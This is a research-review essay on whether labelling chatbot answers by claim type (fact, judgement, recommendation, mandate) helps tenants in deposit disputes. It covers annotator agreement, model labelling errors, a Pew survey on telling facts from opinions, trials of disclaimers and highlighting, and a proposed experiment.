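Two annotators independently labelled 210 passages from three collections. Their lowest agreement in any collection on whether a passage contained a directive was a kappa of 0.71. Their lowest agreement on the three labels was 0.73, using a version of kappa that counts confusing FACT with SUGGESTION as four times as serious as confusing neighbouring labels. Trained people can evidently apply such a scheme fairly well, but they disagree enough to matter in a legal dispute.

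The three labels also mix certainty with kind of statement, since FACT and JUDGMENT differ in how sure the author is, while SUGGESTION is a different kind of statement. "This part is invalid, truncate it" contains both a description and an order, but gets the single label FACT. A dispute service that copied the scheme would have no label for "It may be compulsory to upload the agreement", which is an uncertain report of a mandate.

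Models did noticeably worse than the annotators. The best of the six combinations of model and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples, got all the labels right on only 52% of the passages. Among the certainty labels, the most common confusion was between FACT and JUDGMENT, with eight errors in one direction and five in the other.

### What wrong labels can do

Liu and colleagues also measured what happens when an agent acts on a model's labels. The agent had to decide what to do with each of 48 instrument recordings, for example keep it, cut it short or flag it for a scientist to review. The table compares the agent's decisions using expert-checked labels with its decisions using labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column is my calculation of how many decisions would have been right if the agent had flagged every recording.

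| Session | Right with expert-checked labels | Right with the model's labels | Right if it flagged everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (17 recordings) | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| B (22 recordings) | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| C (9 recordings) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

In two of the three sessions, the model's labels led to worse decisions than a rule that ignored the notes, mainly because the model marked passages as directives when they weren't. In session B, only 35% of the passages it marked as directives contained one. A chatbot that made the corresponding mistake would label ordinary remarks in its answer as requirements.

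The sample is small, and the agent follows labels mechanically, whereas a tenant can notice that a label looks odd. Still, the result shows that a scheme that works well with correct labels can do harm when a model writes the labels. Trials that use only expert-written labels would not reveal that harm.

### Whether readers can tell facts from opinions

Readers might not need labels if they could already tell the kinds of statement apart. For *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to sort statements into factual ones, which evidence could prove or disprove, and opinions. Pew stressed in the instructions that a factual statement could be false. One of the five factual statements was that the US has the highest health care costs per person in the developed world, and one of the five opinions was "Abortion should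 be legal in most cases".

Americans did clearly better than chance. Most got at least three out of five right in each set, which Pew describes as only a little better than guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get three or more right half the time, but all five only 3% of the time. In the survey, 17% of people with low political awareness and 36% of those with high awareness correctly identified all five factual statements. Roughly a quarter of Americans got most or all of the statements in a set wrong.

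The pattern of mistakes is more useful than the overall score because it suggests that many people used "factual" to mean "true" and "opinion" to mean "I don't agree", despite the instructions. People nearly always thought the statements they called factual were accurate, and they usually disagreed with the factual statements they mistook for opinions. Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their side. For example, 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans classified as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage "is essential for the health of the U.S. economy".

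A tenant may take the label "description" as a guarantee that the sentence is correct, although a description can be false. Wording such as "according to the landlord's email" avoids this problem because it gives the claim's source without implying that the claim is true.

Pew also included two "borderline" statements that fitted neither group. One was "Applying additional scrutiny to Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the U.S.", a prediction of a policy's effect. It is borderline only because the scheme has no category for predictions. The other, that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections", is harder to place under any scheme because "undermined" combines a claim about events with a judgement about how much they matter.

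In a separate part of the survey, most people saw statements attributed to Fox News, *The New York Times* or *USA Today*. The names made no difference to how members of either party classified opinions, and little difference for factual statements. When Pew Research Center attributed factual statements to Fox News, Republicans classified them correctly 77% of the time, compared with 69% for Democrats. There was no gap between the parties with the other two names. Naming a source doesn't seem to show readers what kind of statement they are reading. A label such as "opinion" or "analysis" shows this more directly, but Pew didn't test one.

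### Warnings and highlighting

Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three additions to AI advice that are simpler than claim-type labels. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), they gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong on half of the logic questions. One group saw the plain advice, and the others saw it in one of these forms:

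- **Disclaimer:** a closing reminder to verify the information, because the chatbot might not know the full context.
- **Highlighting:** red or pink shading on words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the argument for an answer without the answer itself, so that readers had to work it out.

The researchers then looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. Ideally, people would switch when the advice was right and keep their own answer when it was wrong. The last column shows the rate of switching when the advice was right divided by the rate when it was wrong, so a value of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often.

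| Logic questions | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three additions made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People shown highlighting or implicit answers also followed right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. That was one of twelve comparisons of the ratio, and its p-value was 0.04, so the improvement may well be due to chance. None of the additions significantly changed how many answers people got right.

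On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had judged it correctly. Readers who saw highlighting rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than readers of the plain version did. The implicit answers took much longer to read and did not lead to better results.

Blanchard and colleagues, whose review covers this trial, conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. More specific information looks more promising. In one study, telling people where a system tends to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

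A claim-type label is similarly specific, since it applies to one sentence and tells the reader something about how to use it. But disclaimers and highlighting are meant to make people doubt advice that may be wrong, while the label "recommendation" is meant to tell tenants that they may reject even good advice. A tenant who became more suspicious of everything might ignore the upload requirement along with the advice, and lose the case.

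Labelling only some sentences brings another risk, because readers may draw conclusions from the missing labels. If the dispute service labels only its mandates, a tenant could reasonably assume that everything else is optional. A requirement that the model failed to label would then be easier to miss than if nothing were labelled. If an answer contains four requirements and the model has an independent 95% chance of labelling each one, it will label all four about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so nearly one answer in five would contain an unlabelled requirement.

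### No direct trial so far

No published trial appears to have tested claim-type labels on chatbot answers. None of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues list tested such labels or compared how closely readers check different categories of content.

The closest proposal, in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026), is to label how a statement relates to its source, with labels such as direct quotation, paraphrase, and deduction that depends on an assumption. In the paper's example, a fictional company reports total revenue of $847.2 million. A chatbot might quote the figure, round it, or infer from the report that the company is doing well. Current checks would count all three answers as supported, but the last also depends on what the reader means by "doing well".

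Sarkar and colleagues haven't yet tested the labels on readers, but they set two conditions that would suit any labelling scheme. Annotators must be able to tell the categories apart reliably, and the distinction must affect what readers do. These requirements can conflict, since finer categories may be more accurate but harder to apply. They also ask what counts as one statement. "The landlord has 30 days, so it's worth writing now" contains a reported mandate and a recommendation. Labelling whole sentences would mean ignoring one of them, but labelling each clause would clutter the page.

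### An experiment that would decide the matter

An experiment on claim-type labels should begin with real chatbot answers, because invented examples tend to be tidier. Researchers would collect several hundred answers about deposit disputes, and at least three housing advisers would independently assign a claim type to every statement. Statements they all label the same way would count as clear, and the rest as mixed. This would give an estimate of the share of statements in ordinary answers that are mixed, which nobody knows.

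Volunteers would then play tenants and earn a bonus that depends on how well their tenant does. Each step they take, such as writing a letter, would reduce the bonus, and skipping a real requirement would lose the case. Each answer would also include advice that is sensible in general but doesn't suit this tenant, who might need a good reference more than the money. Volunteers would therefore earn less if they treated a rule as optional or advice as compulsory.

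Each volunteer would see answers in one of five versions:

| Version | What the volunteer sees |
|---|---|
| Original | The chatbot's own answer |
| Links | The same answer with a link to the source of each rule or fact |
| Careful wording | The links, with sentences rewritten to show their kind, such as "The tenancy statute gives the landlord 30 days" |
| Full labels | The links and the original wording, with a claim-type label on every statement |
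| Mandate labels | The links and the original wording, with labels on mandates only |

The links matter because users of the Air Canada and New York chatbots mainly needed to find the actual rule. If all the benefit came from links, neither labels nor rewriting would be worth much effort. For the last three versions, advisers would prepare half of the answers and a current model the other half, because a real service would have to use a model to label and rewrite answers.

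The two main outcomes would be the share of real requirements that volunteers meet and the share of unsuitable advice that they decline. A version would count as better only if it improved one without making the other worse. For example, a label that made people obey everything would fail this test because it would raise the first share but lower the second. The test guards against the problem in Bo and colleagues' trial, where some additions changed how much people relied on the advice in general.

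The researchers should also record whether volunteers open the links. To separate advice that seemed right from advice that seemed binding, they should ask volunteers what would happen if they ignored each sentence. Blanchard and colleagues likewise recommend measuring how much people doubt and check separately from how much they rely on what they read.

The experiment should run over several sessions because readers may learn to skip labels, as Kent feared readers would skip the word "possible". Bo and colleagues had the same concern about their disclaimer, which people saw only a few times in a study of about ten minutes.

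The three views predict different results:

| Comparison | If labelling every statement is best | If careful wording is enough | If the kinds can't be cleanly separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels and careful wording, on clear statements | Labels do better | Wording does at least as well | Either may do better |
| Full labels and links alone, on mixed statements | Labels still help | Labels add little | Labels make decisions worse |
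| Labels from a model and from advisers | Both help | The model's labels help less than its rewriting | Even the advisers often disagree |
| Full labels and mandate labels only | Full labels do better | Neither beats careful wording | Mandate labels do better |

The last prediction in the right-hand column is based on the earlier point that the arguments for mixed kinds hardly affect mandates. Labels on mandates should therefore still work even if many other statements don't fit a single label.

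The experiment would need to be large. If 40% of volunteers followed the unsuitable advice in one version and 30% in another, the researchers would need about 350 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bo and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, enough to detect a gap of about 19 points in a similar comparison. The difference between labels and careful wording may be smaller than 10 points. If the rates were 35% and 30%, each version would need nearly 1,400 people, and more if the researchers also wanted to compare the model's labels with the advisers'.
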